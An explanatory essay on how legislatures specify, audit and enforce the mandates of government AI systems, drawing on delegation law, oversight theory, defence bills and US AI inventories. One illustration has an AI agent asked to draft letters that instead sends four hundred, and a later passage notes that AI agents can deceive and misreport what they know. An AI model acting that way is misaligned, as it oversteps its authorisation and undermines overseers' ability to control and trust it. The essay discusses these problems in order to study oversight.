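# How legislatures can tell whether a government AI system has exceeded its mandate, and what they can do about it

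## What a government AI system's mandate is and who checks it

Governments use artificial intelligence to review tax returns, process immigration applications and flag suspected welfare fraud. Some of these systems only sort cases or produce a score for an official to read. Others, known as AI agents, use software tools to take actions such as sending letters, changing records or filing forms. A legislature such as the US Congress or the UK Parliament rarely approves a specific system by name. It passes laws and approves funding, and a government body then decides to use AI for part of the work. That body, called the overseen agency, deploys the system and answers to the legislature for it.

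A system's mandate is everything it has authority to do within the limits set by law, budget, rules, contract and technical settings. An out-of-scope action is a single act that the mandate does not permit. It can be hard to tell whether one has occurred, because no single document contains the whole mandate. Different people write parts of it at different times, often without seeing what the others wrote.

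### From the statute to the system's instructions

In a hypothetical case, a housing-benefit office buys an AI agent to help with its claims. Someone adds a limit at nearly every step as authority passes from the legislature to a minister, then to the office and its officials, then to a vendor under contract, and finally to the system.

| Layer | Who writes it | What it adds in the example |
|---|---|---|
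| Statute | Legislature | The office may pay the benefit, check claims and lower future payments |
| Budget | Legislature | £4 million this year for checking claims |
| Rules | Minister | An officer must approve every reduction |
| Policy | Senior officials | The system handles private tenants only |
| Contract | Office and vendor | The vendor supplies software that reads claims and drafts letters |
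| Permissions | Technical staff, often the vendor's | The system's account can open the claims database and the mailing tool |
| Instructions | Caseworkers | "Find claims where the rent has changed and draft a letter for each" |

A lower layer can narrow the layers above it but cannot widen them. A contract for software that also collects old debts, for example, would not give the office the power to collect them. Permissions need separate treatment because they determine what the system is able to do, which can be more than it is allowed to do. In the example, the account can open the mailing tool even though the minister's rules require an officer's approval first. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026), an article on AI and the law of agency, quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel on the same gap among human trustees and advisers, who are allowed to use a delegated power for fewer purposes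 than they could.

American law limits how much power Congress may hand to an agency. As Caputo (2025) summarises in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it must delegate questions of major significance in very explicit terms. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended the practice by which courts deferred to an agency's reading of its own statute, so courts need not accept an agency's view that the law allows its AI system.

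*New development* (2026), an article in *Public Money and Management*, identifies three handovers where control may weaken: from human users to AI agents, from senior officials to junior ones who work with AI agents, and from officials to the private firms that build the systems. All three happen below the level of the legislature, which makes them hard for a committee to examine.

The chain of delegation can extend beyond the AI system. AutoGPT, an early AI agent that Kolt describes, could create further agents to help with a task. Under the common law, a human agent may generally appoint a helper only when the principal's words or actions give good reason to think the principal consents, or in an emergency when the two cannot communicate. If a mandate doesn't mention helpers, it is unclear whether an AI system may appoint them.

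### Four ways of exceeding a mandate

The housing office could end up outside its mandate in any of these ways:

- The agency never had the authority. The statute lets the office lower future payments, and the office has the system demand repayment of past ones. The software works exactly as its designers intended. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts by an unlawful method of averaging income, is the best-known real case.
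- The agency puts the system to a new purpose. The office lends its claim-checking system to the immigration ministry, which uses it to choose whose homes to visit.
- An official orders something unlawful. A manager tells the system to put claims from one district at the back of the queue because the district votes for the opposition. The office has every right to manage its queue, but not on that ground.
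- The system acts beyond its instructions. A caseworker asks for draft letters, and the AI agent opens the mailing tool and sends four hundred of them.

All four cases involve out-of-scope actions, because the law is part of the mandate. But a reviewer who compares the system's conduct with its instructions will catch only the four hundred letters. To find the unlawful debts, the reviewer must compare the instructions with the statute. The reviewer will catch the visits only if they know what purpose the office first gave for the system, and the manager's order only if someone recorded who gave it. The remedies also differ, because new software would not fix the use of a power that the legislature never granted.

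The categories can also overlap. If the caseworker had typed "deal with the rent changes", the letters might be the system's error or the caseworker's, and people would have to argue about what the words meant to decide which.

### Rules, scores and agents

How far anyone can state a system's scope in advance depends on the kind of software.

A rule-based program follows rules that people wrote in advance, such as lowering the benefit by £20 if the rent falls by £20. Those rules define its scope. An auditor with the code can in principle work out what the program will do with any claim and compare that with the statute, although this may take months for an old program with thousands of interacting rules.

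A statistical model learns patterns from past cases and returns a number, such as the likelihood that a claim contains an error. It will return a number for any claim with the right fields filled in, including kinds of claim that were absent from its training data. Inspecting the model therefore reveals little about its scope, which depends on whose claims officials score, what they take the score to mean, and what they do with it. Suppose the housing office bought a model to choose claims for a second look and then began stopping payment on every claim that scored above 0.8. The office would have gone outside the mandate without changing the software.

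The mandate of an AI agent has to cover its conduct. Kolt describes these agents as language models joined to resources for planning, memory and the use of outside software, so that a user can set a goal and leave the steps to the machine. In his running example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000, but does not specify the platform, the kinds of transactions or the customers the agent may approach. Similarly, a public office that tells an agent to clear a backlog of unanswered letters has not said whether the agent may close old claims or telephone people.

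Human agents face the same vagueness. Under the common law, as summarized in the standard American reference, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, must go back and ask. Kolt expects AI agents to need something similar. Part of an AI agent's scope is therefore determined only while it works, and two fair-minded reviewers could disagree about whether a particular act fell within it. Permissions and written prohibitions reduce that doubt, but I don't expect any list of them to remove it.

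### The principal-agent problem

Economists and political scientists study arrangements like this as a principal-agent problem. The principal delegates a task, and the agent, which may be a person, a ministry or a machine, carries it out. Problems arise when the agent has more information about its own conduct than the principal does (information asymmetry) and when the agent's behaviour departs from what the principal wanted.

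An employer knows less than a job candidate about the candidate's abilities, and once the work is done, cannot easily tell how well it went. Legislatures face a severe form of this information asymmetry. Richardson (2020) observes that the executive is often the only source of information on a policy issue, and that the president's budget office coordinates what agencies tell Congress. Congress has sometimes responded with laws that require an agency to report to it directly, without the White House's prior approval.

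According to Caputo, an agency's aims can diverge from the legislature's because of capture by outside interests or pressures inside the agency. Lawyers call the resulting room for manoeuvre "agency slack", and Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?* points out that a principal who checked every detail would gain little from delegating. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a disagreement between scholars who assume expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating amounts to abdicating, and those who trust oversight to prevent this.

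*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies principal-agent theory to AI systems. A system's outputs can depart from the principal's goals because of biased training data, model errors or a badly defined objective, even though the system has no career to advance. The theory usually assumes that the principal sets the terms of the deal, but governments often take a vendor's standard product and may later lack the staff to do without it.

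They derive three difficulties from this. Assessability is whether the principal can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Dependency is whether the government can still take the task back once human expertise has gone. Contestability is whether anyone can effectively challenge a decision. A legislative committee needs the answer to all three to be yes, because it cannot judge conduct it cannot understand, and an order to switch a system off is of little use if nobody remembers how to do the job.

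Wuttke and colleagues then tested how the British public reacts. They showed about 1,200 people short descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions human officials did the work, in some AI did routine parts of it with clear benefits, and some added a warning about one of the three difficulties. Descriptions that mentioned only the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 but also increased the feeling of having lost control. With a warning added, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 on a seven-point scale to between 5.36 and 5.43. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read a warning wanted less AI in government.

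Public satisfaction with an efficient service is poor evidence that the service is under control, because participants' views in the experiment shifted sharply once they heard about the risks. The experiment measured feelings about hypothetical scenarios, so it cannot show that any government has lost control of a system.

Kolt doubts that any of the usual remedies for a misbehaving agent would work on software. Pay and bonuses appeal to self-interest, which AI agents may not have in any useful form, and many of their failures come from incompetence anyway. Monitoring is costly when a system works faster than people can follow. Other AI systems could monitor it, but they may have the same faults. Punishments such as fines and prison terms have no obvious effect on a program.

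The law is currently consistent with this view. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" that cannot be agents in the legal sense, although it qualifies this with "at present" and some scholars dispute it. This is fairly convenient for a legislature, because the agency cannot plead that the system was a separate actor, and sanctions have to fall on the agency, its officials or the vendor.

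Caputo is more hopeful than Kolt. He argues that legislatures and courts already use procedure to supervise bodies more expert than themselves. A judge who cannot tell whether an agency reached the right answer can still check whether it gave reasons and considered the evidence. Caputo would ask the same of AI systems. His proposal depends on the stated reasons being the real ones, as administrative law requires of agencies. Kolt considers it an open scientific question whether AI agents accurately report what they "know", and notes that they can already deceive people. Until researchers can answer that question, a system's explanation of its own conduct needs checking, much like the word of an official with a stake in the matter. Economists have used formal models to study such officials' incentives to report truthfully.

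### Who does the checking

A country's constitution determines who can demand an explanation. In a parliamentary system, the government holds office only while it keeps the legislature's confidence, and ministers normally sit in the chamber and answer there for their departments. This check is weakened because the majority that can remove a minister usually belongs to the minister's own side. In a presidential system, voters choose the legislature and the executive separately, so an opposition party may control the committees, but it cannot bring down the executive by a vote of no confidence and must work through laws, money, hearings and subpoenas. According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), the framers of the US Constitution expected Congress to investigate as the British House of Commons did, and left the power implied. Clinton and colleagues (2014) found that when the president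 comes from the opposing party, Congress has less influence, relative to the president, over agencies overseen by more committees. An AI system that touches welfare, privacy and procurement could easily fall under several committees. Both kinds of legislature also rely on an independent public auditor that reports to them, such as the US Government Accountability Office or the UK National Audit Office.

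Legislators must also decide how to divide their attention. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrols" from "fire alarms". In police-patrol oversight, the legislature starts inspections itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field or holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2020). In fire-alarm oversight, the legislature sets up procedures that let outsiders complain, sue, leak or publish, and oversight begins when one of them does.

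McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a rational legislator would prefer alarms to patrols, in reply to critics who took the scarcity of patrols as a sign that Congress neglected its duty. A patrol takes staff time and reaches only a sample of what an agency does, while an alarm system leaves the work of monitoring to people with a stake in the outcome. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, add that an agency may behave better if it expects complaints. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees also use their responses to alarms to look good to interest groups and constituents.

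MacDonald and McGrath report that committees still patrol, spending considerable resources on monitoring. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had thought. Elaine Kamarck, in a study discussed in LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*, nevertheless sees a declining willingness to patrol.

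The main objection to relying on alarms is that the people who sound them may report errors selectively or complain too often. Cameron and Gordon draw on the economist Canice Prendergast's point that clients complain when an agency refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when it grants one by mistake. If the housing office's system wrongly cut a thousand payments and wrongly raised another thousand, the committee would hear about the cuts but not the increases. Outsiders with extreme views may also complain so often that nobody listens. Simple signals can mislead even when people send them honestly. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent when the field is complex and their political overseers receive only coarse information.

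AI systems weaken the case for alarms further, because someone has to notice a problem before raising an alarm. A tenant whose claim sits at the back of a queue may not know that software put it there. If she does complain, the committee still has to establish whether she is right. Cameron and Gordon, writing about elections, concluded that a challenger's alarm informs voters only if they can verify it with almost no effort, since otherwise the accused can dismiss it as fake. The housing office could dismiss the tenant's complaint in the same way, because the office and its vendor hold the records that would prove her point.

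## Writing a mandate that conduct can be checked against

To answer a complaint like the tenant's, a committee needs the office's records and a limit precise enough to compare them with. Many authorisations lack such a limit because they name only an aim, such as preventing fraud, and leave the means to the agency.

### From "detect fraud" to nine clauses

Suppose a benefits agency runs an AI agent that takes 200,000 actions a month. An action is any single step in handling a claim, such as opening a tax record or sending a letter. The legislature wants the agent to compare claimants' declared income with their tax records, and to write to claimants when the two differ. It does not want the agent to suspend or reduce payments, or to use any other data. The agent's authority should lapse after 24 months, by which time it will have taken 4.8 million actions.

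Now suppose the law says only that the agency may use AI to "detect fraud". The agent reads claimants' bank statements, scores people by neighbourhood, and freezes the highest scorers' payments until an officer has reviewed them. The agency can defend all of this. Bank statements are evidence of fraud, scores direct officers to the likeliest cases, and a freeze stops money leaving while they check. A critic could reply that freezing a payment is not detection. She may be right, but the dispute is about what "detect" means, and nobody can argue that over each of 200,000 actions a month.

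A clause is testable if two reviewers, working separately from the same records, would nearly always agree on whether an action broke it. The clause therefore has to refer to things that appear in the records, such as an opened file, a changed payment or a date.

| Subject | Clause | What a reviewer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The system compares a claimant's declared income with taxed income for the same months | The claimant, the two figures and the period in each comparison |
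| Data | It reads the claim file and the income fields of the tax record, and nothing else | The list of files and fields that the system's account opened |
| Permitted acts | It may send a standard letter about a difference of more than £50 a month | Each letter with the comparison behind it |
| Forbidden acts | It may not suspend or reduce a payment, or start a process that does so without an officer's decision | Every payment that fell after a letter with the officer's decision |
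| People affected | It handles adults with a current claim, except those who have a guardian | The claimant's status on the day of the action |
| Duration | Its authority lapses 24 months after its first live action | The dates of the first and latest actions |
| Changes of model | The agency tests each new version and notifies the committee 30 days before using it | The version behind each action with the versions notified |
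| Records | Each action leaves an entry with the time, claim, instruction, data read, act, version and responsible officer | The number of entries with counts from the mailing and payment systems |
| Stopping | The agency switches the system off within an hour of discovering a forbidden act | The time of discovery with the time of the last action |

The records clause requires an action log, which shows what a system was told, what it read, what it did and who authorised its actions. Most of the other clauses depend on this log.

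The second half of the forbidden-acts clause is needed because a clause that covers only the AI agent's own acts would miss suspensions that the agent triggers in other systems. Suppose each letter the agent sends asks for a reply within 14 days, and an older program at the agency automatically suspends any claim with an unanswered letter. People would then lose their payments because of the agent's letters, even though the agent itself had not suspended any claims.

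Even a carefully drafted data clause can't fully prevent the agent from using information outside the two permitted sources. A language model learns from a huge body of text before the agency buys it, so it may guess a claimant's nationality from a surname, and the list of opened files would still show only the permitted sources. The mandate should therefore also require the agency to run invented claims that differ only in the name and check whether the agent treats them differently.

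Some limits can be absolute, such as the forbidden-acts clause, which a single suspended payment breaks. The limit on incorrect letters has to be a rate, because no system will send every letter correctly. If the agent sends 50,000 letters a month and 1% of them rest on the wrong person's tax record, 500 people get a false accusation or something close to it, and the agency may call that rare. The legislature should decide beforehand what rate it will accept, and over what period, because people who choose the number after the errors come to light will tend to choose one that suits them.

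The stopping clause needs a time limit for a similar reason. If the agent works at a steady pace around the clock, it acts about every 13 seconds, so an agency given a full day to switch it off could let through more than 6,600 further actions.

A mandate needs a separate clause on model changes because a vendor can replace the software while keeping the product's name, and test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's draft defence authorisation for fiscal 2027, is a useful example. It would stop the US Department of Defense from signing or renewing a contract that uses AI unless the contractor submits a "functional bill of materials". The document would list each model's version and supplier, what any AI agents can read, write and execute, and who changed which component, when and why. The contractor would have to be able to deliver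 an updated copy within 48 hours of a request.

A document like this could show the benefits committee, before the agent's first live action, whether the agent had permission to write to the payments database. But under the bill, the contractor gives the document only to the department. To see it, the committee would have to add a clause requiring that it be sent to them too.

### General rules for a class of systems

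Legislatures don't have time to write nine clauses for every system their governments buy. They can instead set general rules for a whole class of systems, approve the riskiest deployments one at a time, or attach conditions to funding.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took the first course in its draft defence bill, completed in June 2026. The US military's use of AI had escalated rapidly during the war with Iran (Small Wars Journal, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the draft would require that human operators be able to supervise AI systems, intervene, terminate them and take manual control. The systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets. The draft would also create a repository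 of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and prohibit the use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

An inspector could check several of these rules, for example by seeing whether a weapon keeps targeting records or by trying the off switch during a test. The repository is harder to judge, since an empty one could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody reported the problems.

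The central standard is even harder to check. Personnel must "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from an existing Pentagon directive that, according to the Arms Control Association, has lacked a clear definition. The committee's text largely tracks the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which tries to define the phrase by sorting weapons into two levels. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. These levels describe the weapon but don't specify what an officer should look at, how long to take or when to refuse, so a reviewer with complete records of a strike still could not say whether the officer had exercised enough judgment.

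Definitions can also narrow a rule without drawing much attention. The committee took large parts of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which defines the use of force as "kinetic" force against a target. A cyberattack on a power station would probably not count as a use of force under that definition.

The part of Senate Bill 4784 on human oversight comes closer to a testable rule. It would require that a review after any use of force involving an AI-enabled weapon be able to identify the responsible human decision-makers. A committee could pick ten strikes and ask for the names. But the bill leaves most of the detail to the Secretary of Defense, who would have 180 days to issue regulations, so the agency being overseen would write much of its own mandate.

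Other proposals from the same months replace a general standard with specific requirements that a reviewer can check. Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the House. For the Act's first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In *Hands on the Trigger*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes a minimum time for the operator's decision, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defence. The group argues that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp.

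The benefits agency could likewise set a minimum time for officers to decide whether to cut a payment. An action log would immediately show that an officer had approved 40 cuts in a minute. But it would not show whether an officer who waited the required time had read anything, so the rule would catch only the worst cases.

General rules are also hard to apply to software that changes. Under the Coons-Reed bill, a verification lasts three years, which is a long time for an AI model, and it also covers any "substantially similar variant" of the verified system. A vendor will usually have grounds to call an update similar. The 30-day notice in the benefits mandate avoids disputes over similarity because it applies to every new version, though it also produces many notices about trivial updates.

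None of this was law by early December 2026. In July, the House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. After the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. Negotiators were still working on a joint text, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that a new command for autonomous warfare might be left out. If the two chambers don't agree before the new Congress convenes, the bill lapses and the next Congress must start again.

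### Approval of each deployment

The Coons-Reed bill contains a small element of case-by-case approval. The Secretary may exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if he finds it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision, and if he notifies the congressional defence committees. The exemption stands unless any one of them objects within 30 days.

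A court may strike down this arrangement. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision by the vote of one chamber, because binding action requires passage by both chambers and presentation to the president. A single committee's objection seems to have even less legal force. Agencies often respect such objections anyway, since the same committees write their budgets.

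In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes a much stronger form of approval that avoids the constitutional problem. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", the areas of government where abuse of AI would be most dangerous and hardest to undo. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. A statute would then ban AI in those areas by default, except for classes of systems that Congress approved in advance, such as narrow ones unlikely to displace civil servants on a large scale. Agencies could still develop and test systems.

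To deploy an AI system, the president would send Congress a detailed request. It would describe the system and its safeguards, the test results, who may operate the system, which uses are permitted and prohibited, how overseers can monitor it, and which later modifications need no further vote. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would pass an ordinary law authorizing only that deployment. The law could expire on a fixed date or become void if the agency broke any of its conditions.

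O'Keefe models his proposal on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse unlawful orders because they have their own values and fear prosecution, but software built to obey would not refuse. He argues that if a few AI systems did the work of a whole department, their design would matter at least as much as who led the department. He also thinks Congress would find it easier to judge a particular system than to write rules for every possible one. Senators can similarly weigh a nominee's character at a confirmation hearing without first defining good character in law.

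Benefits are not on his list, and he would exempt many agencies entirely. But his deployment request covers most of what the nine clauses cover, with the advantage that the agency that knows the system writes the first draft, which gives the legislature something specific to amend.

O'Keefe raises the objection that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. A polarised legislature could block useful systems for unrelated reasons. He replies that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of soldiers and their daily rations, and that Congress still takes part in major procurement decisions. He would give Congress its own AI research office to provide expertise, but concedes that more resources are unlikely to wake Congress "from its current slumber".

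His historical examples show that Congress can control individual items, but not that it can do so quickly. The defence bill is one of the few large bills that Congress passes almost every year, yet it still had no final text six months after the committee finished its draft. A vendor might replace its model more than once in that time. O'Keefe's answer would be to approve routine modifications in advance, but that again raises the question of how different a new version can be before it counts as a new system.

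Much of the disagreement about gridlock concerns what should happen when Congress does nothing. The 30-day rule would then allow the system, while O'Keefe's rule would forbid it. O'Keefe's default makes sense for a system that chooses whom to prosecute, because a wrongful use may be impossible to reverse. For an agent that writes to claimants about their income, waiting two years for a vote could do more harm than the errors it prevented.

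### Money that an auditor releases

Congress has also tried funding conditions, which need no vote on the finished system. A funding condition is a clause in a budget law that lets an agency spend money on a system only if the agency meets stated requirements. An independent auditor can decide whether the agency has met them.

The best-known example is Secure Flight, a programme of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) that checks airline passengers' names against terrorist watch lists. It was ordinary matching software by today's standards, but the worries about it were familiar ones. The budget law for fiscal 2005 barred the agency from deploying it, except for tests, until the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on ten conditions:

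- a way for passengers to appeal and correct wrong information
- an error rate that would not produce a large number of false matches
- tests of the system's accuracy under heavy load
- an internal oversight board
- safeguards against abuse by operators
- security against hackers
- policies for overseeing its use
- no specific privacy concerns about its design
- allowances for states with unusual travel needs
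- sound estimates of its full cost

In March 2005, GAO reported that TSA had met one of the ten conditions, the one requiring an oversight board, and was still working on the other nine. Congress repeated the restriction in later budget laws. In May 2009, GAO found that TSA had "generally achieved" nine conditions and "conditionally achieved" the tenth, which covered cost and schedule estimates.

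The restriction lasted four years, through changes of party control in both Congress and the White House. It required the agency to prove that it had met the conditions, to a body that did not answer to it. The delay alone is weak evidence that the conditions improved the system, because TSA also had management problems and halted development in 2006 to rethink the programme. But by 2009 passengers had an appeals process, and GAO had examined the system's accuracy and security. TSA had not finished its work on any of these when the first report came out.

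Some of the ten conditions are much easier to test than others. It is easy to check whether an oversight board exists, but the law gave no figure for a "large number" of false matches, and a determined critic can find a privacy concern in almost any design. GAO had to work out what would satisfy such conditions, so Congress had in effect left part of the drafting to its auditor, which may well have been better at it.

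The spending ban covered deployment but exempted tests, so it did not prevent a TSA contractor from collecting more than 100 million commercial records containing personal information during testing. In July 2005, GAO reported the collection and said that TSA's privacy notices had not fully disclosed it to the public. O'Keefe would also exempt development and testing from his proposed ban, but he says that Congress must define them carefully to prevent abuse. Secure Flight suggests that the definition should limit the data an agency may use in a test.

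For the benefits agency, the budget law could withhold money for live use until the auditor had confirmed that the agent's account cannot change payments, that the action log records every test action, and that the off switch works. An auditor could check all three in weeks. The condition would have to apply again after each major change of model, because checks on an earlier version would be weak evidence about a later one. Congress still uses milder conditions like this. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's defence bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

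### Why every mandate has gaps

However carefully the legislature writes the nine clauses, the agent will meet cases that nobody considered. Suppose a claimant's tax record contains a stranger's earnings because a thief has used her identity. The mandate lets the agent write to her about the difference in income, but not warn her about the theft. Or suppose another claimant answers his letter with a message that suggests he may harm himself. A person would call someone, but the only contact the mandate permits is letters about income.

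Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. The drafters can't foresee every event, and planning for the ones they can foresee soon takes more time than it is worth. Words are also imprecise, and even "income" may or may not include a loan from a parent. O'Keefe adds a difficulty specific to AI. He has argued elsewhere that governments should build their systems to follow the law, but he accepts that a clever system could still exploit a loophole, because doing so is legal.

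A legislature can choose how a mandate treats actions it doesn't list. If the mandate forbids them, a reviewer can easily recognise any action outside the list, but the agent can't warn the woman with the stolen identity. If the mandate permits everything it doesn't forbid, the agent can warn her, but it can also do many things the legislature would have banned had it thought of them. The legislature could instead forbid unlisted actions but require the agent to refer any case it can't handle to a named officer. This seems the best choice for the benefits agency, provided it employs enough officers to deal with the referrals.

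In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), the political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan study the same trade-off in laws addressed to human officials, asking why some laws tell officials exactly what to do while others leave them free. A detailed law keeps officials closer to what the legislature wanted, but it takes time and knowledge to write and prevents officials from using their own expertise when circumstances change. A vague law avoids both problems, but officials may use their freedom for purposes the legislators dislike.

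Huber and Shipan expected legislators to write more detailed laws when they disagree with the executive and have the capacity to draft them, and less detailed laws when they can rely on courts or other means to correct officials later. They tested this mainly on health-care laws from US states and labour laws from parliamentary democracies, using the length of a law as a measure of its detail. The results broadly supported their expectations. Vague mandates are therefore often deliberate. Legislators who trust the current government may give it a broad mandate to "detect fraud", which then remains in force when later legislators face a government they don't trust.

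Length is a reasonable measure across hundreds of statutes, but a poor guide to whether anyone can check conduct against a particular one. The Coons-Reed bill runs to more than twenty pages and still leaves open what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. The benefits mandate would fit on one page. It sets strict rules for payments and data, where the harm is serious and the records are clear, and few rules for the wording of letters or the order in which the agent takes cases, where an agency can easily correct mistakes.

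Part of the case for giving officials discretion is that they know things legislators don't and will use that knowledge sensibly. Legislators have long experience of how caseworkers behave when the rules don't cover a situation. They have much less experience of AI agents, and a new version may behave differently from the last. That is a reason to start with a narrow mandate and widen it as evidence accumulates. O'Keefe makes a similar proposal, that Congress expand the scale of a deployment as its confidence grows.

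### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

The widest possible mandate permits whatever the law doesn't forbid. In January 2026, the US Department of Defense decided to add a clause to its AI contracts allowing "any lawful use" of the systems it bought. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had a contract with the department and refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

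Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the company's case in a public statement that February. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a contract limited only by existing law would let it use AI to assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

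The department replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It mainly objected to a supplier having a say. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company dictate the terms on which it makes operational decisions. The democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a president and their representatives can question a secretary of defence, whereas Anthropic is unelected.

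When the company held out, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage government systems. Anthropic sued. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California granted the company a preliminary injunction, as O'Keefe recounts. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. In another provisional order on 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case.

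The litigation concerns how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, so it won't determine what an AI system used by the department may do. Judge Lin's order left the department free to stop using Claude, and OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. A restriction that exists only in a contract lasts only as long as the agency keeps that vendor, and the public and legislative committees may never see it.

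Congress could write the same restrictions into statute, which would bind the department whichever model it bought. Bloomberg Law (2026), in *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, links the Senate committee's draft to the dispute and reports that it would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Coons-Reed bill, which the committee largely followed, contains a similar ban but exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". An official who buys location records lawfully could claim that exemption, and on that reading the ban would still allow the use that Amodei had described. The Arms Control Association considers the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals. A testable version would name the data, as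 the benefits mandate does, and prohibit the department from using AI to search purchased records about people in the United States without a warrant.

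## Finding out which systems exist and what each may do

A committee can use a mandate like the benefits agency's only if it knows the system exists. Without a list, legislators may first hear of an AI system when something goes wrong with it. Many governments therefore keep an official list of the AI systems their agencies use, called a register or inventory.

### What an entry should contain

A committee needs each entry to give the system's legal basis, purpose, data, permitted acts, vendor, model version and responsible official. The US federal inventory supplies some of these. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects the entries, published *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which lists every question an agency may have to answer.

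| What the entry should give | What a committee can do with it | Closest question in the US inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Compare the system's work with the statute | None |
| Purpose | Notice when the agency puts the system to a new use | What problem the AI should solve |
| Data | Check whether the system may read those files | What data trained or tested the model, and whether the use involves personal information |
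| Permitted acts | Tell a system that drafts letters from one that sends them | What the system's outputs are |
| Vendor | Find the contract | The vendor's name |
| Model version | Check whether old test results still apply | None |
| Responsible official | Call a witness | An email address, which the public copy may replace with a general one |

The question about outputs suits a model that returns a score, but it works poorly for an AI agent because the answer "a letter" could mean that the system drafts letters for an officer or that it sends them itself.

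Each entry describes a "use case", meaning one scenario in which an agency uses AI, so one model can appear in dozens of entries. For 20 common uses of commercial products, such as writing code or first drafts of documents, OMB lets an agency certify that the use exists instead of reporting each case individually. Separate entries for every office with a writing assistant would make the other entries hard to find. An agency must still report a use individually if it is "high-impact", but the agency makes that judgment itself, so it could report a tool that drafts accusations of fraud on the same line as one that drafts press releases.

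### The American inventory

The inventory of AI uses began with an executive order in the last weeks of the first Trump administration. Congress then put it into law with the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which directs OMB to require each agency to list its current and planned uses, share the list with other agencies and publish what it lawfully can. The five-year requirement will lapse by early 2028 unless Congress renews it. Agencies don't have to send their inventories to Congress, so a committee sees only the public version unless it asks for more. OMB confirmed that agencies must report only to it, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

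The early inventories were poor. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO examined 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had listed about 1,200 uses in total. Only five of the 20 gave full information on every use. The other 15 left gaps or made errors, such as omitting whether a system was still in planning, and two listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations on the inventories and related duties. Agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025, according to a later GAO review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

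The latest inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. About half (1,818) were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and most of the rest were still in development.

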